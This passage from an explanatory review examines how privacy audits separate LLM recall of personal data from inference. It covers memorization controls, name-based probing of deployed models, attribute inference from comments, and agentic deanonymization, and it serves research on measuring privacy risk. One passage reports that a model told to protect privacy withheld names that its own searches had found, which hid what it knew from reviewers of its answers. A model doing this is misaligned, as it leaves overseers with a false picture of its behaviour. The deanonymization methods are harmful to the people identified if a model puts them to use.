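One low-scoring example was "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", with a ratio of 3.0. Jaworski investigated the Watergate scandal, and the model must have learned his name and job from many documents. The low ratio suggests that the model didn't depend on this passage, but producing the name still counts as training-data recall in the sense used here, because training data about Jaworski made it possible. The 55% to 90% figure is therefore not the share of facts about people that models guess, since some of those sequences may be facts that a model has learned so well that it no longer needs the original wording.

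A guess from a surname creates the opposite problem, because it can pass both controls. For the prompt "Halina Brzostek-Lowe speaks" and the answer "Polish", the longest common run of letters is "li", so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. If the model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.6 after this prompt and an average of 0.0002 after random web text, the ratio is 3,000. The answer looks memorized by both measures, although the model may only have inferred it from the Polish surname.

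Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that most measures of memorization compare a model's probability with some reference, and that what counts as memorized depends on that reference. Random web text is a reasonable reference for stock phrases but a poor one for a question about Halina. A better reference would be the same sentence with another Polish name that the model has never been trained on. If "Polish" is just as likely in that sentence, the surname is enough to explain the answer.

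Another option is to remove the cue. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested student essays, they started the prompt just after the previous mention of the personal detail being tested, so the model couldn't copy a phone number, for example, from earlier in the essay. The model could still guess the detail if the person's name remained in the prompt.

### The dispute over the Enron emails

The Enron emails show how much an estimate of leakage depends on the choice of control. Luo and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included these emails. It completed 333 addresses, or 0.95%. Luo and colleagues attribute the hits mainly to the names of people and organisations in the prompts. But the average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a much smaller gap than in the multilingual models, so overlap alone explains less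 of the difference between hits and misses.

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, found that GPT-J and two Pythia models leaked real contact details that weren't in their input. The researchers held ten-turn conversations that usually began with the first twelve words of a real Enron email and then asked for contact details. In some conversations, the software also retrieved Wikipedia passages that contained none of the target addresses or numbers. The researchers counted a detail as leaked only if it exactly matched a real one and didn't appear in the model's input. This removed 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks in the main experiment.

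Their rule is weaker than a limit on overlap. If the opening email lists several addresses in the form first.last@enron.com, a model can put common names into the same format, and some of the results will belong to real employees. Some of the remaining leaks could therefore be guesses, which would probably fail Luo and colleagues' stricter test. The main difference between the two studies is whether a guessable address should count as a leak.

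The conversations also show that text with no information about a person can affect recall. When the software cleared earlier turns, adding retrieved passages reduced leakage by 74% to 83%, and random passages of the same length produced nearly all of that reduction. With retrieval on, keeping the full conversation made leakage 3.6 to 4.9 times as high as clearing it. One likely reason is that the real email from the first turn stayed in the input. A tester who removes cues may therefore also remove wording that triggers recall, and a model that fails to produce an address with one prompt might still produce it with another.

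### Why planted biographies give much higher figures

The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens recalled planted biographies almost perfectly when its training data contained 16 copies of each, while the largest mGPT model completed about 1% of email addresses. Both tests gave the model the text before the missing detail, so the prompts don't explain the gap.

Cues don't explain the high Hubble figure either. Wei and colleagues asked the model to choose an invented person's randomly generated email address from 15 candidates. They designed the wrong candidates to share many characters with the right one, so a resemblance to the person's name would have been little help. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose correctly 86% of the time for heavily repeated biographies, compared with about 7% for random guessing. A model can therefore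 recall an email address under strict controls if the training data repeats it often enough.

The number of copies is the most likely reason for the difference. Wei and colleagues reported results separately for each duplicate count. Luo and colleagues averaged over all the addresses they found on the web, many of which may have appeared only once or a few times. If one address in 200 appeared often enough for a model to recall it perfectly, and the model recalled none of the others, the overall hit rate would be 0.5%, but the people in that small group would have no protection. The near-zero rate for low-overlap addresses suggests that such a group was very small in mC4, or that these models failed to recall it.

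The models' age and size also limit how far the result applies. The mGPT, GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA models tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and the two larger mGPT models were trained on 61 languages. The email hit rate rose from 0.23% for the smallest mGPT model to 1.08% for the largest, but the average overlap for hits stayed at 0.90, so better guessing may explain most of the improvement. However, the larger Hubble models needed fewer copies to memorize a record, so a much larger model might recall addresses that mGPT could not. Luo and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning, which can leave a trace of a record after a single copy.

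Neither control is easy to apply to a commercial chatbot. Anyone can calculate the overlap between a prompt and an answer, but comparing seen and unseen addresses requires knowing what was in the training data. Calculating the ratio requires the model's probabilities and random passages from the training data. Tiwari and colleagues tested only models that had not been tuned for chat, and warn that tuning could bias their estimate of how common an answer is.

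## Asking deployed models about real and invented names

Anyone can ask a chatbot about a real person and then ask the same question about an invented name, without access to the model's probabilities or training data. If the answers about the real person are more consistent, training data about that person may be the reason. Several audits use this comparison. Its main difficulty is that a real name also carries clues about gender, language and origin.

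### Ranking true values against false ones

Staufer designed a method called WikiMem for models whose probabilities a tester can read. It covers 243 kinds of fact from Wikidata, a public database, and turns them into probe sentences such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris". Each kind of fact has one basic sentence and ten paraphrases, because small changes in wording can change the result. The tester completes each sentence with the true value and 100 false values of the same type, such as other birthplaces, then ranks the values using the model's loss. If the true value comes first, the fact counts as memorized for that wording.

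Staufer calls these sentences canaries, which is misleading because nobody planted them in the training data. Probing with them only measures how much probability a finished model assigns to each one, for whatever reason.

The ranking also corrects for what the model would predict about other people. For a name h and a value v, the score is

s(h, v) = [L(h₀, v) − L(h, v)] − average of [L(h₀, v) − L(h′, v)]

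L is the loss, h₀ is "This person", and the average is over altered versions h′ of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Suppose "Polish" has a loss of 6.0 after "This person speaks", 0.5 after Halina's name and 0.7 on average after altered versions of her name. The first bracket is 5.5, which makes "Polish" look strongly tied to Halina. The second is 5.3 because the altered names make "Polish" almost as likely, so the score is only 0.2.

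The "This person" terms cancel, leaving the average loss for the altered names minus the loss for the real one. The correction therefore depends entirely on how well the altered names preserve the original's clues. If a model doesn't treat "Enaj" as a woman's name, the score for "female" will still include the model's guess based on the name "Jane".

Staufer tested five kinds of fact about 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. With Llama 3.1 8B, the true value ranked first in 38.8% of wordings for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group. Counting a fact as memorized if any wording succeeded raised the rate for the well-known group above 80%. Adding other facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates in every model, whereas fuller prompts had helped the Hubble models recall planted biographies. The Hubble prompts repeated text from the training data, which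 may explain the difference.

### Adapting the method to commercial models

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, extended the method to models available only through a company's service. These services don't calculate the loss on a sentence the tester supplies, so the researchers' tool, LMP2, gives the model a sentence with a broken last word, such as "Halina Brzostek-Lowe speaks in Po", and asks it to restore the word. LMP2 uses up to five wordings of the sentence and tests each with 21 endings, which are the first two characters of the true value and 20 random pairs of characters. With one true value and five wordings, that makes 105 prompts, five of which contain the start of the right answer.

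For models that report probabilities, LMP2 ranks the answers by

score(v) = 0.95 × c(v) / c_max + 0.05 × p(v)

Here c(v) is the number of prompts that produced the answer v, and c_max is the count for the most frequent answer. The last term, p(v), is the average probability of v after subtracting its probability for a generic "Person". Suppose a model answers "brown" 40 times, with p(v) = 0, and "blue" 20 times, with p(v) = 0.6. "Brown" scores 0.95 and "blue" scores 0.475 + 0.03 = 0.505. "Brown" wins even though the model is just as likely to give that answer for a generic "Person". The subtraction has little influence on which answer ranks first, and the description of LMP2 includes no correction for similar names.

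To check the new method, Staufer and Morehouse ran it and the original on the same Llama model and 100 well-known people. The overall rates were similar, at 53.5% for the new method and 47.4% for the original, but the rates for individual facts differed greatly. The rate for gender was 5.6% with the original method and 53.9% with the new one, while the rate for birthplace fell from 77.0% to 41.9%. Staufer had suggested that safety training caused the original's low rate for gender. Another possible reason is that similar names often suggest the same gender, so the original method subtracts much of the guess.

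The random character pairs are meant to serve the same purpose as WikiMem's false values. In this check, removing them all changed the overall rate only from 53.5% to 53.0%. Every remaining prompt contained the first two characters of a true value, so the random pairs had provided little competition.

### Famous people and invented names

The main audit covered 50 attributes and eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere Command A, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 4B. For each attribute, Staufer and Morehouse tested 100 famous people with known values and 100 invented names. They made the invented names by combining common first names and surnames from different origins. They then searched Google for each name and several misspellings, and dropped any name for which Google suggested a correction.

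They measured accuracy on the famous people with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (here, the share of true values that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Grok-3 had the highest average F1, 0.54, followed by GPT-5 with 0.47. Qwen3 4B scored 0.19 and Ministral 8B 0.16. The scoring was strict in places. For example, GPT-5's answer of "Japan" for the artist Hokusai's residence counted as wrong because the recorded residence was Uraga, a Japanese town.

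Some of the high scores may overstate recall, though. Staufer and Morehouse point out that a random guess at a full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, while GPT-4o's precision on famous people's birth dates was 0.83. But the prompts contained two digits of the true date, and the scoring also accepted answers that language software rated as similar to the truth. Such software may rate two different dates as similar, which would help explain why even Ministral 8B scored 0.84 on birth dates.

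Mothers' names are better evidence of recall. Grok-3's precision was 0.71 and Ministral 8B's was 0.02, although both received the same two-letter hints and were scored the same way. The hint alone therefore can't explain Grok-3's result.

Invented people have no true values to check, so the comparison with famous people uses confidence, a measure that is close to 1 when one answer dominates across the prompts and close to 0 when many answers share the total. Confidence was consistently higher for famous people than for invented names. The gap was smallest for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. It was very large for Ministral 8B, which had near-zero confidence for invented names and moderate to high confidence for famous people.

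Training data about the famous people probably accounts for much of this gap, but the invented names were not a clean control. A Polish first name with a Japanese surname gives conflicting clues about language and origin, which could make the model's answers vary more even if it recalled nothing about the famous people. The prompts about invented people also couldn't include the start of a true value, a hint that may have made the answers about famous people more consistent.

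### Confident defaults

A model that gives everyone the same answer will have high confidence, because its answers agree across wordings. The audit found many such defaults, including "male", "blonde" and "bisexual". Models also described people as "ambidextrous" when asked which hand they use, and gave "+1", the dialling code for the United States and Canada, as a phone number. For famous people's net worth, GPT-4o had an average confidence of 0.85 and a precision of 0.01.

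Staufer and Morehouse propose that confidence separates recall and inference from guessing, which they define as inconsistent output. The defaults are a problem for that proposal because they are consistent guesses. In a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) report that confident defaults were most evident for invented names. They also conclude, more cautiously than in the first paper, that output alone can't distinguish recall from inference or population guesses.

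A default answer can also be correct. When asked how many people someone had killed, models often answered "0", which is true of almost everyone. So even a confident, correct answer doesn't show that a model has learned anything about the individual.

### What GPT-4o got right about ordinary people

Staufer and Morehouse then invited 303 residents of 19 EU countries to test GPT-4o on their own names. Each person chose three attributes, entered the true values and judged the answers. The top answer was right 45% of the time overall, and at least 60% for 11 of the 50 attributes.

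| Attribute | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 7 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 51 | 84% |
| Native language | 43 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 39 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 31 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 10 | 71% |
| Awards received | 2 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 19 | 63% |
| Country of citizenship | 18 | 62% |
| Place of education | 6 | 60% |

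The result is narrower than the figure of 11 suggests. Only three people tested awards, eight tested the number of people killed and ten tested their place of education. Most of the better-tested attributes are easy to guess. A first name usually indicates gender, and 62% of the participants were men, so answering "male" every time would have been right for most of them. A surname often suggests a language and nationality, and a region of origin makes some hair and eye colours more likely.

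GPT-4o did much worse on facts that often appear on web pages but can't be inferred from a name. Participants said their occupation was online in 25 of 30 cases, but the model got it right only twice. It got the academic degree right in four of 23 cases, although 20 of those degrees were online. If most of the model's right answers had come from recalling personal web pages, we would expect it to do better on these facts. But some answers may be wrong because LMP2 tends to cut longer answers down to one word, so these low figures don't rule out recall.

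Other comparisons also suggest that names mattered more than individual records. Accuracy was 50.3% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for those with common names (50.0%). Facts about a particular person should be easier to recall when the name is rare, so recall should have made accuracy higher for rare names.

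The best evidence for recall is that accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. However, this comparison combines all the attributes, and these differed in both how often they were online and how often the model was right. Gender was online in 93 cases and almost always right, while weight was rarely online and rarely right. A fairer test would compare people within one attribute, for instance by checking whether GPT-4o was right about eye colour more often for people who had posted theirs than for people who had not.

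Participants considered only 4% of the answers privacy violations, and their most common reaction was "neutral". Still, 72% wanted popular models to erase or correct personal data that the models generate about them. Participants also mostly avoided testing the most sensitive attributes. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers caused the most concern and medical conditions were also near the top, but fewer than 3% of the 303 participants tested either one. GPT-4o got none of the four phone numbers or nine medical conditions right, but these are too few attempts to tell us much about the risk.

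### Uncommon values and the two-letter hint

Staufer and Morehouse considered whether GPT-4o was simply giving the most common answer. Its accuracy stayed fairly high for less common values, such as blue eyes, which it would have got wrong if it had answered "brown" for everyone. The researchers found a similar pattern for gender, sexual orientation and hair colour, and argue that naive guessing can't easily explain it. They call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that clues from names may have contributed. Some of the less common values also came from a single participant.

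This evidence rules out the crudest kind of guessing, but the prompts themselves could also explain the correct answers. For a blue-eyed participant, some prompts would have read "eye color is bl", which a model with no information about that person could easily complete as "blue". For a brown-eyed participant, those prompts would have ended in "br". Because the hint changes with the true value, a model could be right about uncommon values without recalling anything or even using the name. For gender, the hints "ma" and "fe" fully determine the answer.

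The hint is less useful for some attributes. "Po" could begin either "Polish" or "Portuguese", and Portugal and Poland were the two countries with the most participants, so a model would need the name, or training data about the person, to choose between them. The hint can also fail when it contains nearly the whole answer, as it does for blood types such as "O+", which are only two characters long. GPT-4o was right in six of 15 blood-type cases, perhaps because answers to the other prompts outnumbered those to the prompts with the hint. Even so, the uncommon-value result can't count as evidence of recall until a control removes the hint's effect.

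### Swapped names and same-name strangers

The most direct control would be to keep the hint and change the name. For a blue-eyed participant from Poland, the tester would run the same prompts with an unused Polish name, then with "This person", and finally with the participant's own name but without the true characters.

| Name in the prompt | Characters of the true value | What the model could use |
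|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | Yes | Recall, name clues, hint, general frequencies |
| Unused name of similar origin | Yes | Name clues, hint, general frequencies |
| "This person" | Yes | Hint, general frequencies |
| Participant's own | No | Recall, name clues, general frequencies |

Suppose accuracy for eye colour were 74% with the participants' own names, 72% with unused names of similar origin and 60% with "This person". Clues in the name would then add 12 percentage points, and training data about the participants would add at most about two. If accuracy with the unused names were 62% instead, the case for recall would be much stronger.

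The unused names would have to suggest the same gender, language and region as the real ones, unlike the audit's mixed-origin names. The test would also need many more people. With about 54 answers, the margin of error on the 72% accuracy for eye colour is roughly 12 percentage points, so a small effect of recall would be undetectable.

People who share a name offer another control. For example, one woman called Anna Kowalska might have blue eyes and another brown. Without a hint, the prompts about them are identical, so the model can't reliably be right about both. If LMP2 produces "blue" for the first and "brown" for the second, only the different hints can explain it. This control works for attributes that vary among people with the same name, but not for gender or native language, which most of them will share.

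Even a clear advantage for the real name wouldn't prove that the training data was about the participant. Staufer and colleagues note that many people share a name with someone well known, and the model may attribute facts about the well-known person to them. Adding a town or an employer to the prompt would help identify the right person, but would also give the model more to infer from.

### Later audits and products with web search

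The eight models in the LMP2 audit are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may recall more about private people. Audits from later in 2026 covered somewhat different questions. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) tested how models judge people when a text doesn't contain enough evidence. It paired the names of public figures with invented profiles that were written to contradict the public record, so an answer that matches the real person is likely to come from training data. The audit found that prominent names can bias a model's judgments. For control names, the researchers screened out notable people using Wikidata, but they acknowledge that some of the remaining names may still belong to private individuals.

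Web search is another source for what a model says about a person, and LMP2 doesn't test it. *Who Gets Named* (July 2026) examined when models that answer from web sources name individuals. It identified 57 combinations of a person and a prompt in which a model had named that person at least once. When the researchers repeated the prompts, the name appeared at a median rate of only 5%. At that rate, someone who ran the prompt ten times would have about a 60% chance of never seeing the name (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

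A participant who finds a worrying answer in such a product may therefore be unable to reproduce it, and a single answer that doesn't name them is weak evidence that the product won't. Search results also change, so the same prompt can draw on different pages a week later. Staufer and colleagues recommend that audit tools export the prompts, model version, time and number of calls, and show how much the answers vary across wordings and repeated runs.

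## Inferring personal attributes and identities from supplied text

In attribute inference, a user gives the model some comments or emails, without the writer's name, and asks for the writer's age, job or home town, whereas audits of deployed models start with a name and ask for facts about that person. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the first comprehensive study of how well large language models do this kind of inference. In one of its examples, a commenter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where this way of turning is common.

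This looks like contextual inference. However, developers commonly train models on Reddit comments, and GPT-4 might have been trained on this user's comments, in which case it could have produced the same answer by recall.

### A test on 520 Reddit users

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the comments themselves and labelled up to eight attributes per user: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to work out. They were at least "quite certain" of 1,066 labels. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of these, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%.

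Guessing from the makeup of the population could explain some of this accuracy. GPT-4 identified sex correctly 97.8% of the time, but a model that always answered "male" would also do well on a forum used mostly by men. The 86.2% accuracy for location is more impressive because the model had to name a place without a list of options. In a separate test on Twitter users, half of them women, GPT-4 identified sex correctly for 90.2%, whereas always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

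The researchers inferred the labels from the comments, and nobody checked them with the users. This makes the labels less reliable as facts about people, but more useful for telling inference from recall. If a careful reader could infer the answer from the comments, the text was enough and GPT-4 did not need to recall anything, though it still could have.

In 51 cases, the researchers needed the forum's name to work out the label, for example when the forum was for people in Houston. The models never received forum names, yet GPT-4 got many of these labels right. It may have used clues in the wording that the researchers missed. But recall is most important to rule out in these cases, because the researchers could not work out the label from the text alone.

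### Where attribute inference stands in 2026

Attribute inference now works on more kinds of text and more sensitive subjects. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred details, and one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%. Counting three guesses can overstate the model's accuracy when a question has few possible answers. For how often someone gets social or emotional support, accuracy rose from 39.6% with one guess to 81.1% with three, largely because three guesses covered most of the options.

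Assistants can also reveal personal information without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants saved notes about invented users and had them answer routine messages on topics such as hotel bookings. A second model then tried to guess the user's sensitive attribute from the reply alone. For instance, a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies suggests diabetes. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never stated the sensitive attribute, but the second model could infer it in 25.2% of cases, given three guesses and five sample replies per case.

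The researchers calculated that 25.2% by subtracting the result of a control run without the sensitive notes. Suppose the guesser named diabetes in 30% of cases with the notes and in 5% without them. The notes would then account for 25 percentage points, and the other 5 would come from chance or from the rest of the user's profile. Because the users are invented and only the notes change between runs, the difference is good evidence that the notes supplied the information.

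Larger models are usually better at attribute inference, at least within a family. In the Reddit test, Llama 2 was right 51% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found a similar trend within the Qwen3 family but not between families, as Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters did better than Qwen3 with 14 billion. We can't tell from this trend whether models infer or recall, since larger models also memorize more.

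### The contamination check

Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the comments. They took the 720 comments that had at least 100 tokens and split each into a prefix and a suffix of exactly 50 tokens. They gave the model the prefix, had it continue with the most likely token at each step, and compared the result with what the user had written.

The main measure was string similarity, which is 1 minus the edit distance. The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, turning "Tuesday" into "Thursday" takes two changes, and the longer word has eight letters, so the distance is 2/8, or 0.25, and the similarity is 0.75.

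The researchers read every continuation with a similarity above 0.6 and found, across all the models they tested, thirteen addresses of well-known websites, two well-known jokes, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme. All of these probably appear many times on the web, so they are not evidence that a model had memorized a particular user's comments. Four other measures, including the longest run of tokens that the two texts shared, supported the same conclusion. The check did not cover the two Claude models in the study because the researchers could send them only a limited number of queries.

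This is good evidence against verbatim recall of the longer comments. If GPT-4 had stored them word for word and they were easy to extract, some of its continuations should have matched. But the check covered only 12% of the comments because the rest were too short. It also used only one prompt per comment, and a different prompt might have extracted more.

The larger gap is that a model can retain a fact about someone without being able to reproduce their comments. Suppose the Melbourne commenter had written in another thread, "I moved here from Perth in 2010, and Melbourne coffee is better." A model might link this user to Melbourne but retain none of the wording, and it would then fail to continue the hook-turn comment. Duan and colleagues found a similar weakness in membership tests.

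The task is to profile an unnamed writer, so recall would help only if the model could also connect the comment with the right person. It might do this from an unusual combination of details or from writing style. For a user with a few ordinary comments, both recalling the person and making this connection seem unlikely, especially as the Hubble models needed several copies of a biography before they recalled it well. Recall of the person therefore probably contributed little to the 85.5%. This conclusion rests on the difficulty of such recall, and the contamination check adds little support.

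### Invented people

A model can't recall facts about someone who does not exist. For this reason, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) used invented people in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, which presents SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 comments by 300 such people. GPT-4 wrote their profiles, including a description of each person's writing style. Language models then wrote comments as these people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to reflect the profile without stating its attributes. The researchers reviewed every comment and kept 1,110 attribute labels.

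Models do about as well on these people as on real ones. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o the comments and asked it directly for the attributes, and it was right 88.7% of the time on a subset of 700 labels. That is slightly above GPT-4's result on the real Reddit users, although the models, labels and scoring rules all differ. The *GraphProfiler* result shows that a model can reach this accuracy without recalling anything about the person, which is stronger evidence for inference than the contamination check.

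Using invented profiles makes the test less realistic. Most people on Reddit are not trying to reveal their income or birthplace, so real comments may contain fewer clues than the synthetic ones. Yukhymenko and colleagues also kept only labels where the human reviewer's conclusion matched the invented profile, which removes people whose comments give a misleading impression. A language model asked to write like a 60-year-old farmer may also rely on stereotypes that the model being tested shares, so the answer may be easier to guess than it would be for a real farmer. Human readers could barely tell the synthetic comments from real ones, but comments that sound natural can still contain too many clues.

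Invented details can also make a test harder. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models questions that required reasoning about the text. On questions whose answers changed with the replacement, all nine did worse. The models had the same kind of evidence, but they reasoned better about familiar names. SynthPAI partly avoids this problem because its invented people live in real places. But if a model scores lower on fictional people than on real ones, we can't assume that recall of facts about the real ones explains the whole difference.

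Synthetic data can become contaminated too. SynthPAI and its labels have been public since 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on the answers. The control works best with profiles that researchers have just generated and not yet published.

### Text written after training

Another way to exclude memorized text is to use text created after the developer collected the training data. Unlike synthetic profiles, this text has real writers and real clues. Researchers don't yet seem to have used it as a control for attribute inference, but a study of interviews comes close and also shows the method's main limitation.

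On December 4, 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026) found in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that models with web search could link six of 24 transcripts to specific publications. Li sent Anthropic the first examples a day after the release, so the models behind them could hardly have been trained on the transcripts. But the scientists were describing work they had already published, and those papers, their authors' names and perhaps the authors' biographies could have been in the training data for years.

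The same applies to most attributes. Someone who posts a comment next month will have the same birthplace as when they posted ten years ago. To exclude recall of the person as well, researchers would need writers with almost no earlier presence online, such as teenagers or people who recently started posting. These people aren't typical internet users, and they may reveal less or write about different things. New text also has new topics and vocabulary, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to recall. And the control stops working when developers train the next model on newer data.

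### Removing the decisive clue

Researchers can also test the same writer's comment with the clue removed. If GPT-4 answers "Melbourne" because of the hook turn, it should give that answer less often when the comment mentions only a slow intersection. Swapping the clue is a better test. If the comment mentioned a "Pittsburgh left" instead and the answer changed to Pittsburgh, the model would clearly be using the text.

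Staab and colleagues ran a similar test with a commercial anonymization tool from Microsoft, which replaced the places, organisations, dates, ages and other details it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The results below cover the five attributes the tool was supposed to hide, grouped by how hard the researchers had found each label to determine.

| Difficulty for human readers | Accuracy, original comments | Accuracy, masked comments |
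|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The large drop for the easiest labels suggests that GPT-4 had relied on details stated in the comments. Masking had less effect on level 3, where a reader has to reason from slang and indirect hints that the tool doesn't detect. Level 4 often requires looking something up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool masks such names. Level 5 had only 13 labels, so the drop there is a single answer.

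The accuracy that remains after masking could come from other clues, from guesses based on what is common in the population, or from recall. Khan and colleagues removed clues more selectively, by deleting the posts their system had cited for each prediction. They then ran the system again and compared the result with what happened when they deleted the same number of random posts by the same user. They did this for 30 SynthPAI users and 30 real Reddit users whose attributes GPT-4o had inferred correctly.

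For the real users, accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3% without the cited posts and to 88.3% without the random ones. For the invented users, it fell to 66.4% without the cited posts and to 80.9% without the random ones. The random deletions provide a baseline because the researchers had selected cases with correct answers, and some of those would probably have been wrong on a second run anyway. In each group, removing the cited posts lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points more than removing random ones.

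A correct answer is weak evidence of recall, even if the system still gives it after a clue is removed. After its main evidence was deleted, the system was still right about nearly three quarters of the real users and roughly two thirds of the invented ones, whom it could not have recalled. People mention their work, families and money repeatedly, so deleting a few posts usually leaves other clues. The real users were also tested only on age and sex, and sex is easy to guess.

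Editing the text also makes it less realistic. Comments full of asterisks look odd. Deleting a post may remove wording that would have triggered recall, so a changed answer does not strictly prove inference. Replacing details with false ones creates contradictions. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) did this to interview transcripts, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their original answer.

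### From attributes to names

Deanonymization, which links text to the person who wrote it, needs recall or retrieval as well as any inference. If an email mentions the writer's grandmother in Łódź, a model can infer that the writer is Polish using only general knowledge. But if the email doesn't include the writer's name, Halina Brzostek-Lowe, the model has to get it from the training data, a search result or a list of candidates in the prompt.

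Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who the users were because all of them had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers gave the agent descriptions of the users with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Its precision was 226 / (226 + 25), or 90%.

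Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym, because anyone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying hard to stay anonymous. They expect the precision to hold for other users better than the 67% figure will.

The agent could have inferred someone's profession or city from the description, found matching people through web search, and recalled names or facts from its training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most developers train on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn profiles. They acknowledge that the search engine makes it hard to isolate what the model contributes. The figure of 226 is a result for the whole system and can't be divided between inference, recall and search.

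### What remains without web search

Wen and Li ran the same models with and without search, which makes it easier to separate what a model looks up from what it recalls or infers. They had GPT-5.4-mini write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, and then removed the names. With search, the best five of 15 setups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without search, three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified 15% to 28%.

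These identifications also show that a contamination check like the one on Reddit comments can miss a model's recall of facts about a person. The interviews were new, so no model could have memorized them, and testing whether a model could reproduce their next 50 tokens would have found nothing. The models had to infer who fitted the description, but the names could only have come from training data about these people.

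Even when search was available, it did not always supply the name. In 22.4% of the interviews, Kimi K3 identified the right person and had searched for the name before any result could have shown it. When the researchers reran those interviews without search, the model was still right in 81% of them. In another 19.1%, the name appeared in the results first, and Kimi K3 was right in only 25% of these without search. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the corresponding rates without search were 80% and 18%. Whether the name appeared first in the model's query or in the results is therefore a fairly good guide to whether it came from recall or retrieval. But some people could be identified either way, so the contributions of recall and retrieval can't simply be added together, as in the example of the nurses' web pages and emails.

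The people in this test had all publicised themselves, and Wen and Li warn against treating the results as an estimate for the general population.

A model may find a person's name without giving it in its answer. When instructed to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named none of the people in a sample of 143 interviews, but its searches had returned the right person's name for 62% of them. Researchers who looked only at the final answers would conclude that the model had failed to identify anyone.

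### Whether better results from more reasoning count against recall

Lermen and colleagues argue that memorization can't fully explain their results, because models did better when they reasoned for longer before answering. This suggests that the models were working the answer out. The evidence comes from experiments in which the model had to match profiles from two collections that the researchers supplied, not from the separate test with 338 users and web search.

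In one experiment, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. When they set the threshold for accepting matches at 99% precision, meaning that 99% of accepted matches were right, the model found 45.1% of the true matches with high reasoning effort and 36.0% with low effort. At 90% precision, high effort brought no gain (54.2% and 55.0%). In another experiment, they matched Reddit users across forums by their comments about films. High effort raised the share of users matched at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%.

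The argument depends on recall being more or less immediate, so that extra reasoning helps only with inference. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) give strong reasons to doubt this in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested three models with reasoning on and off, using factual questions, most of which required a single fact and no chain of deductions. All three models recalled more with reasoning on. The gain was no larger for the more complex questions, as it should have been if reasoning helped mainly by breaking problems into steps.

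Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more accurately when researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, than when reasoning was off. Its accuracy was 26.2% versus 20.6% on one set of questions and 55.4% versus 45.7% on another. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to be useful. Real reasoning worked better than filler, partly because the model wrote down related facts that made the answer easier to recall.

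Reasoning may improve recall especially for little-known people. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones. Leading models could recall 10% to 20% of facts only with reasoning. So if a model had memorized something about a Hacker News user, we would also expect it to do better with more reasoning. The improvement therefore does little to distinguish recall from inference.

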